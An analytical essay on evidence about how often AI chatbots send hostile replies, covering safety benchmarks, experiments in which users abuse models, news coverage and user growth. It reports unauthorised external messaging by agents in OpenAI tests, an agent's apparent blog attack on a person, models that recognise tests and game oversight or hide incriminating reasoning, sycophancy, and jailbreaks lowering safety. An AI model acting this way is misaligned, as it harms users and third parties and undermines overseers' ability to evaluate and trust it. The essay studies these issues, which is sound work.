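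For agents, the nearest equivalent is a test of messages that they send without permission. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol communicated externally without authorisation at a rate of 12.9%, compared with 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra. When the models were also given rules about asking for approval, as they are by default for users, the rates were 8.4% and 1.4%. If MJ Rathbun's operator was telling the truth, the agent's blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh was a message of this kind. The test doesn't measure whether the messages are hostile, but an agent that asks before publishing gives its operator a chance to stop an attack.

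### Outside benchmarks

A shared benchmark would solve some of these problems because an outside body could give every company's models the same prompts. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one of the best known. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, and that safety fell for every model tested when the prompts included jailbreaks.

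The name "standard use" is slightly misleading, because AILuminate's standard prompts are also designed to draw out harmful answers, though without special tricks. The ratings suggest that current models usually resist straightforward requests for harmful content, but that determined users can still get around the models' training. Provoked hostile replies are therefore unlikely to have disappeared. We can't infer much from either finding about unprovoked hostile replies, such as one sent to a student who pastes in homework.

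Almost all leading developers publish scores on tests of ability, such as general knowledge and programming, but Stanford HAI found that they rarely publish results on shared benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar qualities. The companies' average score on an index of transparency rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. One of the major gaps was disclosure of how models affect people after release, which would include information about hostile replies.

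### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it does with real users. This assumption is less reliable for recent models, which sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI looks for signs of this in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It calls reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model "metagaming". If the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". The company lists awareness of being evaluated as one limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

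This method only detects suspicion that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. So a newer model that rarely mentions tests could be less suspicious, or it could just write down less of its suspicion.

A model that recognises an audit could be more polite to the simulated user than it would be to a real one, so its score would make it look more polite than it is. This should be less of a problem in tests built from real conversations, because they look like ordinary use. That is another reason to prefer OpenAI's simulation of ordinary traffic to invented scenarios, despite the simulation's other weaknesses.

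Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during trials with real users. OpenAI deliberately makes these tests hard, which could easily lower a model's score more than recognising the test might raise it.

Test awareness probably matters least for replies like Gemini's, which looked like a malfunction. A model that malfunctions when given an odd combination of quiz questions would probably do so whether or not it detected a test. To catch that failure before release, Google would have needed to try very similar questions, or run enough ordinary conversations for such a failure to occur by chance.

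## Experiments in which users insult the assistant

Most safety tests ask a model to write abuse, but a few researchers have sent abuse to a model and studied its replies. Users are rude to the assistant in only about 0.9% of conversations, according to *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), so researchers can collect such exchanges much faster through experiments than from logs. But any hostile reply in these experiments is provoked, so they reveal little about cases like Vidhay Reddy's, in which nobody had insulted Gemini.

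Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, current models responded to personal abuse mostly by disengaging or continuing the task. In the other, ChatGPT answered angry people with sarcasm, swearing and a threat to damage a car.

### Five messages of rising abuse

For *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, William Guey and colleagues wrote eight scripts, two each about coding, factual questions, planning and writing. Each script starts with a neutral request, then moves through frustration, an insult and personal abuse to sustained abuse in the fifth message. The task is harmless and stays the same throughout. The researchers ran every script three times in English and three times in Chinese, for 48 conversations per model. They tested eight models in July 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and added no standing instructions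 of their own.

Three other language models labelled every reply by majority vote. The main label, "hard disengagement", means the assistant said it would not continue, without setting a condition or offering a way to resume. "Soft withdrawal" covers milder steps, such as pausing or closing the exchange with an offer to help later. Separate labels mark whether the assistant offered further help, did some work on the task, or objected to the user's tone. The table shows how many of the 48 final replies received each label.

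| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Help still available | Some work on the task | Objection to tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
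| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro left for good in half of its conversations, typically with a short closing line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here". It never mentioned the insults. Claude Fable 5 nearly always objected to them and withdrew, but it offered to return every time. Grok 4.5 mostly objected and kept working. The samples are small, so Gemini's true rate of leaving for good under these scripts could be from 36% to 64%, and a model that never left for good in its sample could still have a rate of up to 7%.

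The models rarely left before the end. The judges found no hard disengagement in the first three replies of any conversation, four cases among the 384 fourth replies, and 62 among the 384 fifth replies. The researchers also ran conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never insulted the model. On the scripts used in both versions, the models left for good in 1 of 64 frustrated conversations and 11 of 96 abusive ones. Insults therefore seem more likely than repeated complaints to make a model leave, although the two sets of messages also differed in other ways. The overall rates in English and Chinese were almost identical.

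A fixed script sends the next insult regardless of the model's reply, whereas real users react to what it says. In the 2023 logs, Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to become hostile right after the assistant apologised, and this held for 20 of the 23 models they could compare. An apologetic model might therefore face more abuse in real use than in a scripted experiment.

A larger gap for counting hostile replies is that the study has no label for counter-insults, though one would be easy to add. If a model had called the user an idiot and then fixed the code, the judges would have recorded some work on the task but not the insult.

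Guey and colleagues have published all 2,240 replies, so anyone could check them for insults, but they don't report how many contain one. Their paper offers only indirect evidence. Human coders read all 896 replies from the last two turns to check the labels, and the paper doesn't describe any retaliation. A model that regularly insulted users back would have been hard to overlook, but a few snide remarks could easily have gone unreported because the coders were looking for something else.

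Leaving is not a hostile reply under the definition used here, because it neither threatens nor demeans anyone. Some users may still find it rude when Gemini leaves, especially if they wanted the code fixed.

### Features that end abusive chats

The models in this experiment could say they were leaving but could not end the conversation. In four cases, a model said unconditionally in its fourth reply that it was leaving. The researchers sent the fifth message anyway, and in three of those cases the model did not say unconditionally again that it was leaving.

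In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to close a conversation in its consumer chat app. The company instructs the models to do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks for it. The models are not supposed to use the feature if users might be about to harm themselves or someone else. After Claude closes a chat, the user can't send new messages in it but can start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

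Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly as a precaution in case its models' welfare matters morally, which it considers highly uncertain. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and in simulations it tended to end such conversations when it could. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI can now terminate a conversation* described the feature as unique. The feature also seems hard to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reported an attempt in which the model "just kept chatting".

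Letting a chatbot end abusive chats could reduce provoked hostile replies without changing how the model responds to insults, because it cuts off the long exchanges where such replies are most likely. Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations worked the same way but applied to everyone. The experiment doesn't show how often Claude closes chats in practice, because Anthropic described the feature as part of its own app and the researchers reached the Claude models through OpenRouter.

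### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), of Lancaster University, examined whether ChatGPT 4.0 would return insults as people do. They used five real arguments over parking spaces, which people had filmed and posted on YouTube as examples of rude or nasty behaviour. They had already studied how the people in these videos returned each other's insults.

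At each step they gave ChatGPT the conversation so far, with the prompt "Give me the most plausible response by Xn to Yn". X and Y stood for the speakers' identifying letters, and n for the turn number. Afterwards they asked ChatGPT to explain its choice. ChatGPT sometimes asked them to confirm that the offensive material was for academic research.

They scored every turn, human or artificial, with the same formula:

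impoliteness = 2 × (insulting or threatening set phrases) + (impolite words) + (1 if the turn uses "you") + (adjustment for length)

Before the adjustment for length, "Idiot!" scores 3, two points for the phrase and one for the word, and "you idiot" would score 4. Longer turns are adjusted upward, on the theory that a speaker who says more puts more effort into the attack. A bare "No" scores below zero. The formula measures only open rudeness, so the researchers recorded sarcasm, innuendo and other implied insults separately.

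They compared ChatGPT with the people using a Bayesian mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average difference between the two while accounting for how some turns tend to draw ruder answers than others. It also gives a 95% credible interval, which contains the true difference with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.

- **Overall impoliteness:** ChatGPT averaged 1.04 points. The people averaged 0.53 points more, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.97.
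- **Impolite words:** ChatGPT used about 0.12 per turn and the people about 0.38.
- **Implied rudeness:** ChatGPT used it in 27% of its turns and the people in 9%.
- **Change over time:** ChatGPT's score rose by about 0.08 points per turn, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.14.

The paper doesn't report what share of ChatGPT's replies were impolite overall. An average of 0.12 impolite words per turn means at most about one reply in eight contained an impolite word, although a reply can be threatening or sarcastic without one. ChatGPT was clearly milder than the people, but it replaced some of their swearing with sarcasm.

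In one dispute, a driver asked a man how he would like his glasses splattered all over his face. The man answered with an obscenity. ChatGPT's version of his reply was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" Later in the dispute, it produced a threat to scratch the other person's car with a key. A woman who joined the argument had only said "Excuse me" and asked the man to move, but ChatGPT's version of her reply was ruder, telling him to get a grip.

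Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a hostile conversation can gradually override ChatGPT's safeguards, but the rise in its score over time is weak support for this. The score rose by about one point in twelve turns, equivalent to one additional swearword, and the interval also includes a rise of only one point in a hundred turns. The people's arguments also typically got worse as they went on. A plausible next line in a worsening quarrel has to be ruder than the last one, so ChatGPT's score would have risen even if its safeguards had not weakened.

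They also report that ChatGPT matched the rudeness of the preceding turn about as closely as the people did. The estimated difference was 0.10 points, but its interval runs from −0.44 to 0.65, so the true difference could be as large as the one in overall impoliteness.

### Replying as an assistant and replying in role

The researchers in the Lancaster study asked ChatGPT for a line of dialogue, and it wrote one addressed to somebody in a car park. Nobody insulted ChatGPT itself. Its explanations show that it was writing for a character. In one, it discussed whether "C" should escalate the argument or justify his action.

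The researchers told ChatGPT whose reply to write and asked for the most plausible one. They stress that it responded autonomously and that they never asked it to reproduce the original conversation, which is true of the prompt's wording. But a gracious reply to a threat of violence in a car park would usually be implausible, so ChatGPT's insults were a reasonable answer to the prompt. A willingness to write rude dialogue is enough to explain them, without any other failure of its safeguards.

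The model had a different role in each study, which explains most of the apparent conflict between them. In the first, it was the target of the abuse and answered as an assistant, while in the second it spoke for one party in a quarrel between other people. A single model could easily decline politely to continue when a user insults it and also write a convincing insult when a user asks for one. The studies also measured different things. The first had no label for insults, and the second could not record whether ChatGPT would have ended the exchange, because the prompt always asked for another line.

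The Lancaster replies don't attack the user, so they don't count as hostile here. But they show what a user could get by asking ChatGPT to play an angry driver and then arguing with it. Those insults would be aimed at the user and would count as provoked.

The two situations are not always easy to tell apart in practice. Roose had set a scene for Bing to play along with. Nobody had done so in the Avatar exchange, but a user who keeps correcting a chatbot is also supplying one side of an argument. A model that is good at continuing arguments needs training to respond as the assistant rather than as the other side.

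The publicity for the study left out this distinction. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", although nobody had wronged ChatGPT. A reader who saw only the headlines would probably assume that ChatGPT had threatened its users.

The model was also old by the time the study appeared. According to Desmarais in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, OpenAI identified it as GPT-4o, which is no longer available. The company said it had since improved reliability in long conversations. That may well be true, but nobody seems to have tested a newer model on the same five disputes.

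### Other experiments with hostile or insistent users

*Taming toxic talk* (2026) reports an earlier experiment with real hostile users. Between August 2023 and April 2024, Foote, Kumar and colleagues invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour after moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had rated it toxic. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and later on GPT-4. About 21% of the 553 conversations contained some hostility, including swearing at the bot, dismissing it and trying to jailbreak it.

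The researchers analysed 150 conversations in detail and found that the chatbots "never responded in anger or frustration". Several users found them condescending, though condescension usually falls short of an insult. When the team gave the bots a more casual tone and made them focus less on the removed comment, the share of conversations with hostile users fell from 29% to 11%. The invitation also changed, so the bots' tone may not explain the whole drop.

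If about a fifth of the 150 conversations were hostile, the finding of no retaliation is based on about 30 conversations, and the true rate could still be as high as one in ten. Half the conversations had no more than three messages from each side, which left little time for a quarrel to develop. The bots also had instructions to help people reflect, and the researchers had rehearsed with them by posing as difficult users.

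Still, this study is unusually relevant because of its timing. It began six months after the Sydney episode, and its chatbots already stayed calm with people whom moderators had sanctioned for abusing others. A 2026 model that also never retaliated would be an improvement only on Bing, which nobody tested in this way, and not on these chatbots.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles, many of them impossible, and ordinary questions, then repeatedly told the models that their answers were wrong. Some rejections were neutral and others were aggressive, such as "WRONG! This is pathetic." Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration and despair.

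Google's Gemma and Gemini models were the only ones that showed much distress. In conversations with eight exchanges, the largest Gemma model scored 5 or higher for distress more than 70% of the time, while every model from another family stayed below 1%. Gemma and Gemini attacked themselves rather than the user, calling their own performance abysmal or inexcusable. Gemma's replies sometimes degenerated into capital letters and crying faces.

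In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote that it would not respond to any more messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Gemini 3.1 Pro later left abusive conversations in a similar way, but the two experiments used different versions and different messages, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

In a separate test, an AI auditor tried to upset several downloadable models by dismissing and threatening them. Gemma had the highest scores for fear, depression and frustration, but not for anger. Anger is the closest of the four to hostility, so a model that shows the most distress under pressure isn't necessarily the most likely to be hostile to the user.

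### Why these experiments give no trend

Each experiment tested particular models at one point in time. Finding a trend would require sending the same messages to old and new models and scoring the replies the same way. No published study appears to have done this for insults with models from both early 2023 and 2026.

The Guey study comes closest, with its comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 never left a conversation for good, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months later, did so in 15 of 48 conversations. Final replies with some work on the task fell from 38 to 12. The scripts and judges were identical, and these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance or to the test itself. They could still come from instructions or filters that OpenAI had added around the models. Anthropic's two models differed much less. Neither ever left for good, and both offered further help every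 time.

These figures measure withdrawal, and the figures for insults could be quite different. They do show that a model's response to abuse can change sharply from one version to the next, without becoming steadily more or less patient. Comparing one old model with one new model would therefore provide poor evidence of a trend, even with identical scripts.

Small changes in training may be enough to cause such jumps. Soligo and colleagues found that Google's later training made Gemma more prone to distress, whereas the equivalent training made two other models calmer. They reduced Gemma's strongly distressed replies from 35% to 0.3% using 280 pairs of example replies. Developers can also change a model's behaviour by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 small training sets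 that look ordinary but give a model an unrelated behaviour. Machine-learning researchers who examined a sample of these sets identified the behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A company could make its assistant ruder in this way without noticing until it tested for rudeness.

The choice of simulated user matters at least as much. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) describes an experiment in which three small models advised simulated people who were upset about a colleague, a partner or a neighbour. The researchers measured whether the person became angrier over five exchanges, not whether the assistant was hostile. With the same assistants, 4% to 5% of conversations escalated when the simulated user was the most compliant, and 64% to 84% when it was the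 most stubborn. Instructions to acknowledge feelings and avoid blame lowered the range for the most stubborn user only to 56% to 76%. A 2023 test with the compliant user and a 2026 test with the stubborn one would therefore show a large rise in escalation even if the assistant hadn't changed.

Outsiders can no longer test how the mainstream chatbots of 2023 respond to insults, for comparison with later ones. Microsoft replaced the Bing chatbot of February 2023 long ago, and OpenAI has withdrawn even the much later model used in the Lancaster study. Researchers can still download some open models from 2023, but most people were using other assistants.

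## News attention and the growing number of users

Outsiders can't rerun the chatbots of early 2023, so the public cases are the only evidence that runs from Sydney to the present. Turning those cases into a rate requires knowing how much people were using chatbots and how easily an insult became news. A simple relation connects these quantities:

expected viral episodes = conversations × share with a hostile reply × chance of publicity

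The public sees only the product of three factors: the number of conversations (the exposure), the share with a hostile reply (the rate), and people's readiness to report such replies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI incidents in general, where a raw count mixes people's readiness to report a harm, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per use.

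Very different rates of hostile replies can produce the same headlines, so a newspaper reader could not tell them apart. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or about 900 billion a year. If one reply in 10 million were hostile, users would receive about 90,000 hostile replies a year. If one in a billion were hostile, they would receive about 900. A single viral episode that year would mean that one in 90,000 hostile replies had become news in the first case, and one in 900 in the second.

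The relation simplifies two things. First, the chance of publicity is an average over very unequal cases, since a message telling a student to die is far more newsworthy than a snide remark about someone's spelling. Milder hostile replies would lead to fewer episodes even if the share of hostile replies stayed the same. Second, hostile replies come in bursts. Bing insulted many of its testers in February 2023, but the later insults added to an existing story instead of starting new ones. The number of episodes therefore grows more slowly than the number of hostile replies and understates the size of a large burst.

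### How much use has grown

ChatGPT has the best series of dated user counts. Mengesha and colleagues put its weekly users at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, a sixfold rise in under two years. According to CTV News, OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 1 billion active users. By late September OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users, twelve times the 100 million ChatGPT had a year after launch, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, repeated the figure on 2 November and said it was a gain of 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI was still giving "over 1.2 billion" in early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so either growth had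 slowed or the company was reusing a round number.

These are counts of accounts and browsers, which can exceed the number of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. OpenAI counts people who log in by their login and everyone else by a cookie, a small file in the browser. Someone who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice. It is also unclear when OpenAI began including people who don't log in, so part of the rise could come from adding them to the count.

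User numbers don't measure how much each person writes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the average user's messages had increased by that much, a sixfold rise in users would mean a ninefold rise in messages. The real increase in messages per user may be smaller, because newcomers keep joining, and OpenAI's sample covered only accounts created since October 2025.

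The topics people discuss with chatbots have also changed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. If a model is more likely to give a hostile reply in a long personal conversation than when asked to tidy up a spreadsheet, the overall rate of hostile replies could rise without any change in the model.

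Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in late October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Company figures don't always match outside estimates. In May 2026, Google reported 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while the research firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million, according to The News in Data. Sensor Tower estimated 245 million for Claude. In a filing, SpaceX, which owns xAI, reported 117 million for Grok as of March but did not explain how it counts people who use Grok inside X.

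Copilot is the successor to the Bing chatbot, but its user growth is the hardest to measure. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reports that the Copilot features in Microsoft's Office programs gained 20 million paid users in one quarter. Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers paying by usage grew by more than 75% in a quarter. Neither figure counts the people who chat with the free version, so neither can serve as the denominator for Copilot's rate of hostile replies.

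### What a level count would imply

Suppose the number of viral episodes per year had stayed level while ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million to 850 million. If each hostile reply had also remained as likely to make the news, the rate of hostile replies per user would have fallen by about 84%, to 140/850 of its starting value. But if each reply had become only one-sixth as likely to make the news, the rate would have stayed about the same. The table gives the result for other changes in publicity.

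| Chance of publicity | Rate per user, if episodes stayed level and users rose sixfold |
|---|---|
| Tripled | Fell by 95% |
| Stayed the same | Fell by 84% |
| Halved | Fell by 67% |
| Fell sixfold | Stayed about the same |
| Fell twelvefold | Roughly doubled |

The sixfold figure is slightly too high for year-to-year growth because it compares the beginning of 2024 with the end of 2025. Summer figures are a better match for yearly counts. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in the summer of 2024, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, more than 700 million in July 2025, and about 1 billion in August 2026. If the number of publicized hostile replies stayed level from 2024 to 2026, the rate per user would have fallen by about 80%. The chance of a hostile reply being publicized would have to fall fivefold to account for that whole drop.

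Even if publicity never changed, the small counts would leave the trend uncertain. Suppose a year has three episodes, which is more than the list of public cases contains for any year after 2023. If episodes occur independently, the 95% interval for the true average is about 0.6 to 8.8 a year. Two years with three episodes each could have true averages that differ by as much as a factor of about 7.5 in either direction. Adjusted for sixfold growth in users, the rate per user could have fallen by as much as 98% or risen by as much as 23%. The interval should be wider still, because episodes aren't fully independent. A widely reported insult prompts people to look for others.

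ChatGPT's user numbers are also the wrong denominator for most of the known cases. The five episodes of hostility towards users after 2023 involved Copilot, Gemini, Grok and, twice, Yuanbao, and none involved ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of chatbot use at around 80% early in 2024 and around 60% by the end of 2025. If episodes occurred in proportion to use, the probability of ChatGPT being in none of the three outside China would be between 1% and 6%.

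An obvious weakness of this calculation is that it tests a pattern noticed only after looking at the list. Grok's replies on X are also public, so its insults can spread more easily, without anyone having to post a screenshot. But a new insult from the world's most popular chatbot should easily make the news, and reporters have no obvious reason to ignore ChatGPT in particular. ChatGPT's absence from the list is therefore a fairly good sign that it was hostile less often per conversation than at least some of its rivals. It is less useful as evidence of a trend, because ChatGPT was already much milder than Bing in early 2023.

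### A case where the count and the rate moved apart

Enough data exist to estimate exposure and harm separately for one other fault. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged users, or failed to discourage them, in US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used OpenAI's figures for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and for how often different models gave undesired answers to difficult prompts on the subject. They estimated that undesired answers made up about 60% of the total until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

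Scaling these figures up to all chatbots gave estimates of about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which about 2.4 million and 4 million went badly. The number of bad conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD monitor. Someone who had only the databases would have thought that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous to each person who confided in them, when the share of conversations that went badly had probably dropped by nearly half.

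The estimate is rough and assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT and that answers to difficult test prompts resemble answers in ordinary use. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two, they estimated a 59% probability that exposure rose while the rate fell, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability that the change was too small to classify. Even so, the example shows the risk of inferring a trend in hostile replies from news stories, because here a count rose severalfold while the rate probably fell.

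The same calculation is not yet possible for hostile replies. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, and the range for hostile replies is far wider. A rough upper limit is OpenAI's simulated figure of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, which includes abuse that users asked for. The lower limit is a handful of confirmed cases among hundreds of billions of replies.

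### What the news has covered instead

News coverage of AI risks has grown sharply. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those that contained at least one term for AI and one for risk. The share of such articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, and it rose especially fast after 2022. This suggests that more reporters and editors are now ready to write about an AI failure. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that Daniel Atherton, the AI Incident Database editor, agrees that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

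But most of the extra attention has gone to risks other than hostile replies. Shen used software to find recurring topics in the articles and matched them to seven categories of risk. Four categories had enough coverage to track from day to day: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic or environmental harm. The category that includes toxic content and the one for failures of AI systems did not. Most people wouldn't first read about a rude chatbot in a business newspaper, and coverage in a general newspaper might differ. A count of articles about hostile replies would be a much better measure, but nobody seems to have published one.

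By 2025 the typical news story about a chatbot's behaviour was about too much warmth. An update that year made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, which the company blamed on giving too much weight to people's immediate approval. Booth reported that AI-generated misinformation and discrimination reports fell in 2025, while incidents involving interaction between people and computers rose. The latter included cases of what the press called "ChatGPT psychosis", in which a chatbot had apparently fed a user's delusions. Families of people who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots sued the companies, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards.

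News editors also had more serious AI misconduct to cover, so they would have had good reasons to pass over a chatbot's insult. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack carried out with its programming assistant, Claude Code. From late December, Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children. One estimate put its output at 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. During those same weeks, Yuanbao told its user to get lost. By the summer of 2026, the OECD monitor had an entry on AI systems that lied, ignored instructions or escaped their users' control.

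The shift in news coverage from hostile chatbots to flattering ones is mildly encouraging evidence that hostile replies became rarer. Training a model to please people is likely to make it both less insulting and more flattering, so we would expect this shift in coverage if assistants had changed that way. But coverage could also have shifted simply because editors grew tired of stories about rude chatbots.

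### Would an insult still make the news?

Two viral posts from the autumn of 2026 are useful for comparison with 2023. In September, a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered three instead of four, spelled the word out repeatedly, and did not correct itself. When it gave up and Husk asked whether it now agreed, it replied, "No, it's still three." An OpenAI employee wrote publicly that the voice mode was running an older model and had failed to pass the question to a stronger one.

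This closely resembles the Avatar exchange. In both cases, a chatbot made a simple factual error and refused to back down even though the user was right. Bing went on to accuse the user of deceit in 2023, while ChatGPT in 2026 was stubborn and a little curt but did not insult anyone, and the clip still spread.

Landymore described it as viral "in AI circles", so its audience may have been fairly small. But if a miscounted letter can get news coverage, a real insult from ChatGPT probably could too.

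The other post involved affection. People told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its farewell, and one repost on X passed 14 million views, according to The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026). In one widely shared reply, the chatbot recalled months of conversations about a pregnancy and a newborn, then ended with "Love you, friend." Some commenters laughed, and others were uneasy that an app was competing with a baby for its mother's attention. In 2023, Bing's declaration of love to Kevin Roose was front-page news. That message was much stranger, since it also advised him to leave his wife, but part of the difference in attention is surely that people have become used to chatbots that talk this way.

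The farewells also show that a screenshot can mislead without being forged. The replies were apparently real, but the users had no intention of leaving. Some viewers took one popular video literally, and its creator, Alexandra Cross, later had to explain that it was "a TikTok trend". A hostile reply is just as easy to stage, because a user can ask for an insult and crop out the request before posting the answer. Forgery is easy too, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking a screenshot.

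Fake screenshots can distort the count in both directions. A convincing fake may be recorded as real, and suspicion of screenshots may lead reporters to ignore a real insult. How often either happens is unknown. Shared links, like the one to Vidhay Reddy's conversation, reduce the problem, as do public replies from companies, like Tencent's about Yuanbao. Cases with such evidence are probably more likely to get publicity than a bare screenshot was in 2023.

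News coverage also depends on who receives the insult. Bing's first testers included reporters, researchers and enthusiasts who were looking for odd behaviour and had an audience for it. Today's users are mostly ordinary people, and according to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's users mainly use a language other than English. An international newspaper is much less likely to report an insult to a shopkeeper in Burmese than one to a New York columnist.

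Deepa Gupta's complaint during the Indian trial of Sydney was ignored, but similar messages made headlines three months later. Most of the difference must have come from the launch and the people watching it. If publicity can change that much in three months, a fivefold change over two years is entirely possible.

The press may also want only a few stories on the subject. If editors want about two a year about a chatbot insulting its user, they will publish about two whether users receive a thousand insults or a hundred thousand. Each hostile reply would then be less likely to be reported as such replies became more common, and a steady number of stories would reveal almost nothing about the rate of hostile replies.

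Mild insults have probably become much less likely to make the news since 2023, because they are familiar, hard to verify and less important than competing stories. News coverage is therefore nearly useless for measuring everyday rudeness. It seems unlikely that the chance of coverage has fallen fivefold since 2024 for a severe, well-documented reply, such as a death wish sent to a student who can share the link. The scarcity of such cases while the number of users grew very rapidly is therefore reasonable evidence that severe, unprovoked hostility became rarer per user.

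## What a fair measure of frequency would need

News reports can suggest that the worst replies became rarer, but measuring a rate requires counting hostile replies in a known number of conversations. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Epidemiologists face a similar problem, because doctors miss some cases of a disease and nobody knows exactly how many people could have caught it. Mengesha and colleagues adapted the epidemiologists' approach for AI incidents.

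Their framework begins with a "monitoring question" that specifies a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. In their self-harm study, for example, they asked how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm got a bad response from the chatbot each calendar year.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades each estimate by its source. The top grade is for direct measurements, such as an official register of crashes. The second is for estimates that combine partial sources, and the third is for plausible ranges suggested by experts. The fourth is for evidence so poor that the analyst should not give a number. The analyst gives the result the same confidence as the weaker of the two estimates.

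The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use shrinking | Receding | Concentrating |

If either direction is too uncertain, the result is "unclassifiable". Chatbot use has clearly grown, so the dispute over hostile replies is whether the trajectory is mitigating or escalating.

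The self-harm case counted as mitigating because estimated harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level. The paper misprints the division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3.

The incident databases contributed very little to that conclusion. In the AI Incident Database, both matching entries for 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three general stories, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. In the OECD monitor, the count rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

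The estimated fall came instead from OpenAI's test results for successive models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also from OpenAI, gives it some support, reporting that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by an estimated 65% as the company introduced a new model and extra safeguards.

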